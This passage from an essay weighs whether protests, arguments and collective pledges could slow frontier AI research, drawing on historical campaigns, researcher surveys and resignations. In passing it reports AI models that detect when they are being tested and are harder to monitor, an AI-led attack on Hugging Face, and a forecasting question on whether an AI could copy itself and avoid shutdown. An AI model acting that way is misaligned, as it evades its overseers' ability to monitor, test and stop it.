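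A doctors' group that owned Dow shares had brought the 1970 case to get a shareholders' vote on napalm. Dow held the vote in 1971, and less than 3 per cent supported the proposal. By then Dow had stopped making napalm, because another company had underbid it for the contract in 1969. Some people suspected Dow of losing on purpose. If it did, the protesters got Dow to stop making napalm, but the air force went on dropping napalm made by the new supplier.

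Dow's chemists did not resign in large numbers after the campaign. Few of them had worked on napalm, a simple mixture of petrol, benzene and polystyrene, so the campaign was a poor test of pressure on researchers. It was a better test of whether embarrassment will change a company's behaviour. Dow would have lost almost no revenue by dropping napalm, whereas an AI company that stopped building better models would be giving up its main business.

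### The JASON physicists

The protesters who opposed the JASON group targeted researchers themselves. JASON is a group of academic scientists, at first nearly all physicists, who since 1960 have spent part of their summers working on technical problems for the Pentagon, many of them secret. In 1966 its members joined other scientists to study the bombing of North Vietnam. They concluded that the bombing had not measurably weakened the North's ability to support the war in the South. They proposed cutting the supply routes with a barrier of electronic sensors and mines, backed by air strikes. Many of them hoped this would replace the bombing of the North. The Pentagon built a version and used the sensors to find targets in Laos, but did not stop bombing the North in exchange.

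The public learned of this in 1971 from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war. The following year, protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several JASON members taught. In Paris, an audience at the Collège de France would not let the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann lecture on physics unless he first discussed Vietnam, and he refused. Scientists at a summer school in Corsica confronted Sidney Drell, another member. Many of these protesters were physicists, so the members faced disapproval from people whose respect they valued.

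Radical scientists at Berkeley interviewed members of JASON and published the results in a 1972 pamphlet, *Science Against the People*. Members who defended their work, several of whom opposed the Vietnam War, said that the government needed honest technical advice and that they could do more good inside than outside. They had some evidence for this. In 1967 Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two colleagues had written a secret report for JASON arguing that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would harm the United States, but nobody has shown that it affected any decision.

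The best-known departure came before these protests. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and former science adviser to President Eisenhower, was not a JASON member but helped lead the work on the barrier. He cut his ties with the Pentagon because of the war in early 1968, four years before the occupation at Columbia, after seeing what the government did with his advice. Marvin Goldberger, JASON's first chairman, said long afterwards that the group had made a terrible mistake in getting involved at all. Drell and Richard Garwin, who had also worked on the barrier, continued to advise the government for decades. JASON survived, moved to a different managing institution in 1973, and later took up other subjects, including climate change.

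Like today's frontier AI researchers, JASON members were few and talented and did secret work, and some thought it better for careful people to do it. But they had secure university jobs and worked for JASON only part of the year, so leaving would have cost them little money. Most stayed anyway, which suggests that salaries and shares are not the only things keeping people in work that others condemn. The protests also came too late to stop the barrier, which was already in use. They might have had more effect while the physicists were still deciding whether to take the job, and AI protesters still have the chance to reach researchers at that stage.

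### How campaigners turned Europe against modified crops

Campaigners against genetically modified crops changed the European market for the whole technology in about three years by influencing shoppers, supermarkets and governments. They did not need to persuade the scientists who made the crops.

In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification was. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to it rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. The first modified crops reached Europe in 1996, the same year Britain's government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. News of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in early 1997. Mad cow disease and Dolly made people more suspicious of what scientists and officials were doing with food and animals, though neither had anything to do with the safety of modified crops.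 Newspapers reported on these suspicions, and environmental groups were ready with leaflets and stunts.

Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to take genetically modified ingredients off their shelves. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, agreed in March 1998, and the other large chains had followed by spring 1999. Several governments had already banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 five of them said they would block new approvals. Green parties shared power in some of these countries, so the protesters had allies who could change policy.

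Some activists also destroyed trial plots, often in secret, to make research more expensive. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. This fall is the closest thing here to a direct effect on researchers, but companies also had less reason to test crops they could not expect to sell, and nobody has separated the two causes. Destroying trials is not peaceful protest, and it did not always work. When a group threatened to pull up modified wheat at Rothamsted, an English research institute, in 2012, the scientists released a video asking them to talk instead. The trial went ahead, with an extra £180,000 spent on security.

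People who want AI development paused have looked to this campaign for encouragement, and some of it is justified. The crop protests of the late 1990s were mostly small, but well-timed stunts got plenty of coverage, so a march of a few hundred people need not be a failure. The campaigners also defeated a rich and well-connected industry. They were helped by events they had not caused, such as mad cow disease. PauseAI's sign-ups similarly jumped after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's warning. But mad cow disease had killed people who ate ordinary food, and no AI accident so far has frightened the public as personally.

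A more serious difficulty is that the protesters need allies in power. Hardly any politician supported a pause in 2023, when groups such as PauseAI were new, though members of Congress have since introduced bills to impose one. But Europe's campaigners had sympathisers inside governments, and the American president can veto any bill Congress passes.

The lesson about supermarkets is the hardest to apply. A chain that dropped modified soya could buy ordinary soya, and its customers noticed no difference. A business that drops one frontier model will probably switch to another, whose developer is in the same race. A boycott could still reward a company that made a safety promise, and it would hurt developers more now than in 2023, when they depended far more on investors than on customers. But it is much less likely to reduce total demand for AI, because many people find AI useful in a way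 that shoppers never found modified soya.

The AI industry is also far richer than the seed industry was. Monsanto, the best-known seller of modified seeds, was worth about $25 billion in the late 1990s, or roughly $47 billion in 2023 money. Anthropic was worth about thirty times that when its shares began trading. In 2023 it was still plausible that technology companies spent no more on AI lobbying than seed companies had spent on theirs, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

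European campaigners could also win one country at a time. A national ban stopped farmers from growing a crop in that country, and a few determined governments could delay approval for the whole EU. But if California banned the training of large models, companies could train them in Texas. The American federal government has more power than any single European country had, because of its hold over the supply of chips, but campaigners would first have to persuade it to act.

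Most scientists who have studied the question think approved genetically modified crops are as safe to eat as ordinary ones. The campaign against them is good evidence that public pressure can restrict a profitable technology, but it doesn't show that the public will choose the right technology to restrict. Supporters of an AI pause therefore need a separate argument that AI is dangerous, and opponents cannot assume that a campaign with a weak argument will fail.

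### Whether extreme groups help moderate ones

An indirect campaign depends on public support, so it matters whether the most disruptive protesters attract people to the cause or put them off. The main evidence that they can help moderate groups comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one, which was always described the same way. The first group held marches and teach-ins in some versions and used radical tactics in others. In the animal-rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking offices and dousing delivery trucks in blood. In the climate experiment, they included damaging property and throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees.

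Average support for the moderate animal-rights group was 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest. For the climate group, the figures were 73.15 and 69.31, on a different scale. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from those who had read about radical tactics and one from the rest, the first would support the moderate group more strongly about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the tactics had no effect. People who had read about the radicals saw the moderate group as less extreme by comparison and identified with it more. The tactics of the group they had read about first mattered more than its aims, which made little difference.

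In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by about half a standard deviation, more than three times what the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which encourages comparison.

Polling in Britain has also suggested that disruptive climate protests increased support for mainstream environmental groups. But *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment that found no evidence of such a benefit to a moderate group. Extreme actions, such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure, reduced support for the group responsible. They also made people less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. These losses were larger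 when the actions were more extreme.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a milder result from two studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Disruptive protests turned people against the activists but did not measurably reduce support for the wider movement. Studies this small could easily miss a small drop in support. All the experiments found that extreme tactics hurt the group that used them, but their results differ on whether anyone else gains or loses.

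None of these experiments involved AI, and their participants were members of the public, not the employees whom a protest targets. Stop AI's sit-ins are also milder than most of the radical tactics in the experiments, so any benefit to PauseAI might be smaller than the modest one Simpson and colleagues found. The attack on Sam Altman's house is closer to what Simpson and colleagues' participants read about. But those participants read about two clearly separate groups, and the suspect's reported posts on PauseAI's server make it harder for PauseAI to look separate from him.

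### Researchers or the public

The indirect route has better evidence behind it. Europe's campaigners helped bring about a years-long halt in approvals without converting the seed companies. No peaceful campaign described here achieved as much by trying to sway the people doing the work. Dow's managers accepted the damage to their recruitment, and most of the JASON members who explained their choice defended it and meant to stick with it. The case for the indirect route is still far from strong, because it relies heavily on one unusually lucky campaign, and historians can't test what would have happened in the late 1990s without the protesters.

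Protest aimed directly at researchers can also achieve less, since losing even 5 per cent of frontier researchers would slow the field by only about 1.5 per cent. Addressing researchers can still have some effect. In the *Nature* survey, half of the animal researchers with misgivings had changed what they did, so private doubts can alter a career even where harassment seldom does. A picket can't do much to create such doubts if the researchers inside see it as an attack, and protesters who want to reach the public may choose words that make researchers more likely to see it that way.

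The main weakness of the indirect route is that it is slow. Europe took about three years to turn against genetically modified crops, which is quick for a change in public opinion and policy. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier rate. If that continues, Anthropic will make as much progress during a three-year campaign as it would have made in six years at the earlier rate.

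## Whether arguments change researchers' decisions

Because a public campaign can take years, some people who fear AI have tried talking to researchers directly. An argument makes researchers leave the field only if they hear it, find it sound, judge that their own work adds to the danger, and then quit despite the personal sacrifice. Only some researchers get past each step, so the fraction who leave is the product of the fractions at each step. Suppose 90 per cent of the 3,000 frontier researchers in the earlier example have heard the argument, half of those accept it, and half of those who accept it think their own work contributes. If one in twenty of that last group leaves, the field loses about 34 people.

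About 34 people would leave. If nobody replaced them, research would slow by about 0.3 per cent, a delay of six days over five years. Convincing everyone who has heard the argument would at most double the number who leave. Persuading one in five of the final group to act, instead of one in twenty, would quadruple that number.

### What researchers already believe

The best evidence on whether researchers accept the argument comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. In 2023 it emailed people who had recently published at the leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them took part, about 15 per cent of those invited. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

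Respondents also read a short account of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an advanced AI to do what people want instead of exactly what they ask for. More than half called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than those other problems. Many researchers therefore accept that the problem is serious without concluding that they should change what they do.

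The survey also asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic for humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 675 people answered in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the results of the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

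| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| (of which "much slower") | 5% | 9% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

The figures for 2024 add up to only 97 per cent, so one of them may be slightly wrong. Even so, the share who wanted slower progress hardly changed between the rounds, although the median estimate of the risk doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people favour round numbers and the average rose only from 16 to 18 per cent. Those who already wanted slower progress seem to have become more alarmed, while few others joined them.

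The question told people to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about a rival overtaking them. Still, only about a third wanted to slow down. Competition therefore can't be the main obstacle to supporting a slowdown for most published researchers, who think a slower pace would be no better or would be worse. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Someone who holds both beliefs may think advanced AI is worth the risk.

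Many researchers also worry more about other risks from AI. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent said that the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent, answering in their own words, named existential risk as their main concern.

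These surveys are weak evidence of what the people building frontier AI think. Only 10 per cent of those invited answered in 2024, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented because the companies now publish less. The answers also predate the AI-led attack on Hugging Face and the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. A newer but much weaker poll, by the website Cybernews, questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), but with so few people, chance alone could move that figure by nine or ten points. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or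 stopping.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of a representative sample of staff at the frontier companies. The 1,134 employees who signed a letter asking for a way to pace AI were self-selected, so the letter shows that many staff hold such views but not what share do. Some employees have estimated the risk that AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Both men still worked at their companies when they gave these estimates.

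### What happened when people tried to persuade them

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Most had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the main arguments that AI could be dangerous, listened to their objections and replied. About three-quarters had already heard of AI safety in some form. ChatGPT came out months later, so few researchers can have missed the topic since.

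Maheen Shermohammed and Gates analysed the conversations in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023). The interviewees split fairly evenly on whether the alignment problem was real. A common objection was that developers would solve it as a normal part of making AI work. Others said that people also have conflicting aims and that society copes with this.

Gates asked some of the researchers whether they might work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more or have a specific research question or some incentive. This share probably overstates researchers' interest, since Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

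Five or six months after the interviews, 51 per cent of the researchers said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a good result for a single conversation. But there was no comparison group, people were reporting on themselves to someone they had liked enough to talk to for most of an hour, and doing something new at work could fall far short of giving up a line of research. As in the surveys, it was easier to change what researchers thought than what they did.

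Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, also tested how convincing researchers found different introductions to AI safety. In their pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), 28 conference authors rated several introductions on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. They gave the highest ratings to posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, on how AI systems gain unexpected abilities as they grow, and the lowest to Joe Carlsmith's long philosophical argument that power-seeking AI could end humanity. In general, they preferred technical pieces by people in their own field.

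That preference fits another result from the 2023 survey, in which more than half of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. An argument from a colleague doesn't raise this suspicion, but one from a philosopher or a protester may. However, Gates and Burns had only 28 readers and measured ratings, not changes of career. Researchers may like a text partly because accepting it would require less of them.

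A much longer effort changed even less. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote and argued, and each tried to find out what would change the other's mind.

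*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither the worried group nor the sceptics moved substantially towards the other. The worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

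Most of the sceptics did not earn their living building AI, so salaries and shares can't explain why they weren't persuaded. They agreed with the worried group on much, including that there was a substantial chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, but they doubted it would happen soon. People who disagree about how fast the world can change may not agree until they see it change, and by then there may be little time left to act.

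### Why researchers carry on

Researchers usually begin with the good that AI could do. Dario Amodei has written that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to treat a few years later. To anyone who thinks this way, every year of delay means lives lost. Grace found a more personal version of this argument among people who worry about AI. They reason that if advanced AI would allow very long and happy lives, a short delay would matter little to future generations, but people alive today could die just before they could benefit.

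Others believe that careful people should build advanced AI first. In his resignation thread, Jacob Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff carry on for this reason, whereas many at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. According to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to find one. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. A researcher with this view can fear superintelligence without thinking that today's work is dangerous, although today's models will make self-improvement possible.

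Some researchers also continue because they enjoy the work. Grace described the attempt to understand minds well enough to build new ones as a deep intellectual project that "feels right to take part in". In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to misuse the technology. When Bostrom asked why he continued the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

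Physicists building the first atomic bomb felt much the same. Joseph Rotblat had joined because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. He left in December 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up, and he is the only scientist known to have quit on moral grounds. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right before debating the bomb's use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

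The race with Germany had been the main justification for building the bomb, but when Rotblat and his colleagues learned that there was no race, almost all of them carried on. Similarly, AI researchers who say they would stop if their rivals did may well mean it, but by the time their rivals stop, they may have found other reasons to continue.

Money is the reason people are least likely to offer unprompted, but Coxon was unusually frank about it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and in a talk at Stanford on 9 November he called them blood money but hesitated to part with them because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he pledged to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, according to an AFP interview published in French by Boursorama (2026). By then, most of his former colleagues at Anthropic had become multimillionaires.

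It is hard to tell how many researchers stay in their jobs for the money, because a highly paid researcher who believes in the work would say the same things as one who has persuaded himself to believe in it. Anthropic's stock-market listing offers a rough test, since companies usually bar staff from selling shares for some months after a listing. If many researchers announce doubts and leave soon after they can sell, they probably stayed for the money. If hardly any do, belief in the work or enjoyment of it probably matters more.

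### The people who left

Some prominent researchers have changed course, but they generally credit what they saw AI systems do more than the arguments they read. Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He had heard the arguments about superintelligence for years but thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, until the latest language models convinced him it might be much closer. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, redirected his research towards safety in 2023. He has written that he did not take the danger seriously until after ChatGPT appeared, and that researchers find it painful to accept that their life's work might do great harm. Yann LeCun, who also shared the award, saw the same models and was not alarmed.

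Coxon fits this pattern too. He had spent about three years training models when he resigned, so the case against the work was not new to him. He told Curi that his breaking point was the combination of pressure to win and models that were becoming harder to monitor. Models that can detect when they are being tested had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected the pressure to lead companies to skip steps. Colleagues were calling the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

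Coxon left Anthropic after four months and received no shares, because staff must stay for six months before they own any. This was a real sacrifice given what the shares were worth in November, but his OpenAI holding made it easier to bear, at least until he promised to give the proceeds away. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after a public outcry.

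Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and urged them to use the moment to "call for different conditions", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported. His post had over 115 million views within about a day, but no colleague appears to have publicly given his resignation as the reason for leaving. Someone may have left quietly, and others may have argued for changes inside the companies without outsiders hearing of it. Hubinger, the colleague who responded most visibly, agreed with the warning but stayed.

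El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) counts Coxon as the twelfth person to leave OpenAI or Anthropic with a public warning since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. El Observador leaves out Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, because his farewell message did not give safety as his reason for leaving, though NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* (2026) includes him in its own list. El Observador includes Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work and resigned over its contract with the Pentagon.

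Even if all twelve had been capabilities researchers and nobody had replaced them, the field in the earlier example would have lost only about two days in five years. At least seven of them worked on safety or policy, and some stayed in the field. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic within weeks. Benjamin Mann said that he and the others who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because they felt safety was not the priority there. They built one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, so the most consequential resignation on the list has probably sped up AI research.

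### Whether to ask researchers to quit

In 2022 people on LessWrong, an online forum where many of the arguments about AI risk took shape, debated whether to ask capabilities researchers to stop. The person who proposed it thought that researchers who expected AI to kill everyone were oddly unwilling to try. Those researchers were devoting their careers to the mathematics of safe AI, though many doubted it would work in time. Delay seemed easier, and if a catastrophe was coming, every hour of delay would give billions of people another hour of life. Governments likewise try to slow a hostile country's nuclear programme even if they think it will eventually succeed, partly by persuading its scientists to defect.

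The proposer had already tried arguing with researchers once. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers and researchers, was building large language models and releasing them for anyone to use. Many of its members accepted that AI was dangerous. The proposer joined their online chat, told them they were making things worse, and argued politely with several of them for about an hour. Some conceded that publishing one of their technical advances had been a mistake, and that they had a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work however dangerous it was. Soon afterwards the group began using its models for safety research. But it had hinted at such plans before the conversation, so the proposer could not say how much difference the conversation had made.

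Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, warned against trying this with less tact. He said a researcher who is told that he is hastening the apocalypse will answer "No, screw you, and leave me alone". Worse, he will dismiss a better version of the argument later because he thinks he has already heard it and found it stupid. Byrnes wanted campaigners to treat researchers as future allies and start from what they already believed. He thought bluntness was safer with people who already accepted the danger, which could explain why the conversation at EleutherAI went well. Another participant said that most capabilities researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did not share EleutherAI's views and would react badly to being told that they were speeding up everyone's death.

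Experiments on other subjects give Byrnes some support. *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), by Julia Minson and Benoît Monin, found that meat-eaters judged vegetarians more harshly after imagining how vegetarians would judge their morals. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran three field experiments in which canvassers talked to American voters about immigrants or transgender people. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reported that conversations in which both sides told personal stories without judgement had small effects that lasted at least four months, while conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. None of the participants had to give up a career to change their minds, so the results are better evidence on how to get a hearing than on how to persuade someone to resign.

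The response to Coxon suggests the opposite, though it is only one case. He accused two companies of gambling with everyone's lives, and a senior colleague still agreed with much of what he said. Coxon had done the same work and had just given up shares, so nobody could dismiss him as an ignorant outsider. Byrnes's reasoning also implies that bluntness should work better at Anthropic than at OpenAI, since Anthropic's staff, by Coxon's account, already understand the danger, but nobody has tested this.

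Grace did not think that asking researchers for caution betrayed them. She found that people were often already convinced but had not changed how they lived to reflect the belief, and she thought it was not hard to help them organise and act on it. Gates's interviews suggest that this is harder than she hoped, but nobody interviewed was offered a group to join or another job.

Some people who discussed the proposal thought that outreach should come with an alternative career, since nobody likes just being told to quit. The proposer wanted an organisation that would talk to researchers more than once, compare different approaches and help people find other work. Gates's study of reading material is the closest published work to such a comparison of approaches.

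Arguments about AI risk can also lead people to work on AI. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning that AI will kill everyone, had got many people interested in building AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The proposer thought that talking to people at the leading laboratories avoided this danger because they were already building AGI.

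The more troubling objection was that campaigners would persuade only the researchers who cared most about safety to leave, and the company would be left with those who cared least. A reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an undated appeal to laboratory staff, made the same objection. The reader put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 per cent, and advised worried researchers to stay because their replacements would be almost as good at the work and would care much less about the danger. Those who stayed would also be in place when enough staff were ready to press for a pause.

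Suppose that 600 of the 3,000 researchers are seriously worried, and that a campaign persuades a quarter of them, or 150 people, to leave. If companies fill 135 of those posts with people who are not worried, the worried share of the workforce falls from 20 to 15 per cent. The field slows by about 0.15 per cent, or less than three days in five years. The campaign would have done harm if the 150 people, by staying, could together have held back dangerous work for more than three days. If nobody replaced them, their leaving would delay the field by four weeks, and staying would be justified only if they could hold back dangerous work for longer than that.

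The list of people who left with warnings supports the first half of the objection. Most of those whose jobs are known worked on safety or policy. Coxon, who worked on pre-training, is a rare exception. Biologists' responses to *Nature*'s survey also support it, since their own misgivings had changed their research far more often than activists had.

There is much less evidence that worried people restrain a company by staying. OpenAI had promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, which was about as much formal backing as a safety researcher could hope for. When he left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. One participant in the LessWrong debate likewise doubted that a safety-minded researcher was holding DeepMind back if his name was on its papers about more capable AI.

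Whether the selection effect is a good reason to stay therefore depends on the job. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses someone who might catch a fault, and capabilities research hardly slows. A pre-training researcher who is worried about that research does less of it by leaving, and staying helps only if they act on their doubts. The proposer in 2022 did not want people who were genuinely working on alignment to quit, and thought it more likely that a successfully persuaded researcher would stay out of inertia and could then help move the company towards safer work.

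## What can be done without a binding national law

A researcher who resigns alone slows the field by a few hours at most and leaves the company with one fewer employee who is worried about the risks. If several hundred stopped work together, the company could not replace them within weeks, and nobody would have to be the first to stop. This kind of joint action needs no new law, and employees, voters, customers and shareholders can also take some smaller steps without one.

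### A promise to stop if others do

In a conditional pledge, each person promises to stop only if a stated number of others promise the same. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, applies the idea to seven AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Researchers would leave capabilities work for a fixed number of months once enough of their peers had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. The proposer could not run the scheme and hoped somebody else would, but nobody appears to have started it.

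Whether such a pledge takes effect depends heavily on how many signatories it requires. Suppose that 1,200 of the 3,000 frontier researchers in the earlier example would stop for six months as part of a large enough group, and that the other 1,800 would not stop on any terms. The 1,200 differ in how large the group must be before they would stop.

| Smallest group they would join | Researchers with this minimum | Signatures if the pledge uses this number | Result |
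|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60 | Fails |
| 300 | 140 | 200 | Fails |
| 600 | 500 | 700 | 700 people stop |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1,200 | Fails |

If the organisers choose 300, only 200 people sign, because most of the willing think a group of 300 is too small to justify the risk. If they choose 1,500, all 1,200 sign and the pledge still fails. Only a number between 600 and 700 works. Without a pledge nobody would stop, since even the boldest want a group of 100 and there are only 60 of them. Organisers can't know these preferences in advance, so they might do better to ask each person privately for a number and then find the largest group whose members are all satisfied. In this example, that group is the same 700 people.

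If 700 AI researchers stopped work for six months, research would slow by about 8 per cent with a weight of 0.3 on researchers, or 15 per cent with a weight of 0.6, and the field would lose two to four weeks. The loss would be greater if they included many of the people whose ideas everyone else relies on. The news that 700 researchers had stopped work out of fear might have more effect than the lost work, because politicians would find it hard to ignore.

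The pledge is fragile. If 150 of the 700 signers changed their minds on the day, the other 550 would be in a smaller group than most of them had agreed to join, and could fairly go back to work. Some people might sign only because they expected the pledge to fail. If the signers all worked at one company, its rivals would gain, so the pledge would probably also need a minimum number of signers at each company. One reader of the proposal estimated that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long halt would need staff from Elon Musk's xAI to take part.

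Signing could also be risky. An employer might dismiss people who walked out, and those on the common H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the United States. The organisers would have to check that each signer worked at a frontier company, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to do that through work email addresses.

### Scientists who held back together

The best-known agreement to withhold research followed a failed attempt in early 1939, when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. He feared it would help Germany build an atomic bomb. Several American and British physicists were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. On 22 April it published an estimate that each splitting uranium atom released three or four neutrons, enough to keep a chain reaction going.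 Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about the possibilities.

A second attempt worked better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee at the National Research Council in Washington, and American journals began sending it their papers on fission. The committee asked authors to hold back sensitive results, and the journals recorded when each paper arrived so that its author could claim credit later. Louis Turner's paper on how uranium might yield a new nuclear fuel stayed unpublished until 1946. Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. In 1941 a German team judged graphite unsuitable after testing a sample that was less pure than they thought, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since Germany never gave the project the resources a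 bomb would have needed.

The secrecy did not slow the Americans, who built the bomb. It also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a weapon.

Biologists later agreed to pause some experiments. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and those that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody appears to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for more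 dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later.

The moratorium held for about seven months under very favourable conditions. It covered a narrow set of experiments that few laboratories could do and that no company yet depended on for income. The people asking for restraint were leaders of the field who would have done some of the experiments themselves, and they expected to start again soon. An agreement among AI researchers to avoid one dangerous technique would resemble the moratorium much more closely than an agreement to stop all capabilities research would.

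In the 1980s, academics at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge neither to seek nor to accept funds from President Reagan's programme to develop a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. By mid-1986 about 3,700 academics and 2,800 graduate students and other researchers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments. Officials said they still had more university applications than they could fund, and most of the money went to defence contractors and government laboratories rather than to universities. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for each year, and the boycott may have contributed to this by showing how many physicists doubted that the shield would work. The United States had still spent about $30 billion on the programme by 1993.

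### Staff who opposed their own companies

Google's employees had more direct control over the work they objected to. In 2017 the company agreed to help with the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones. More than 3,000 employees had signed a letter of protest by early April 2018, later rising to about 4,000, or 5 per cent of the workforce. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

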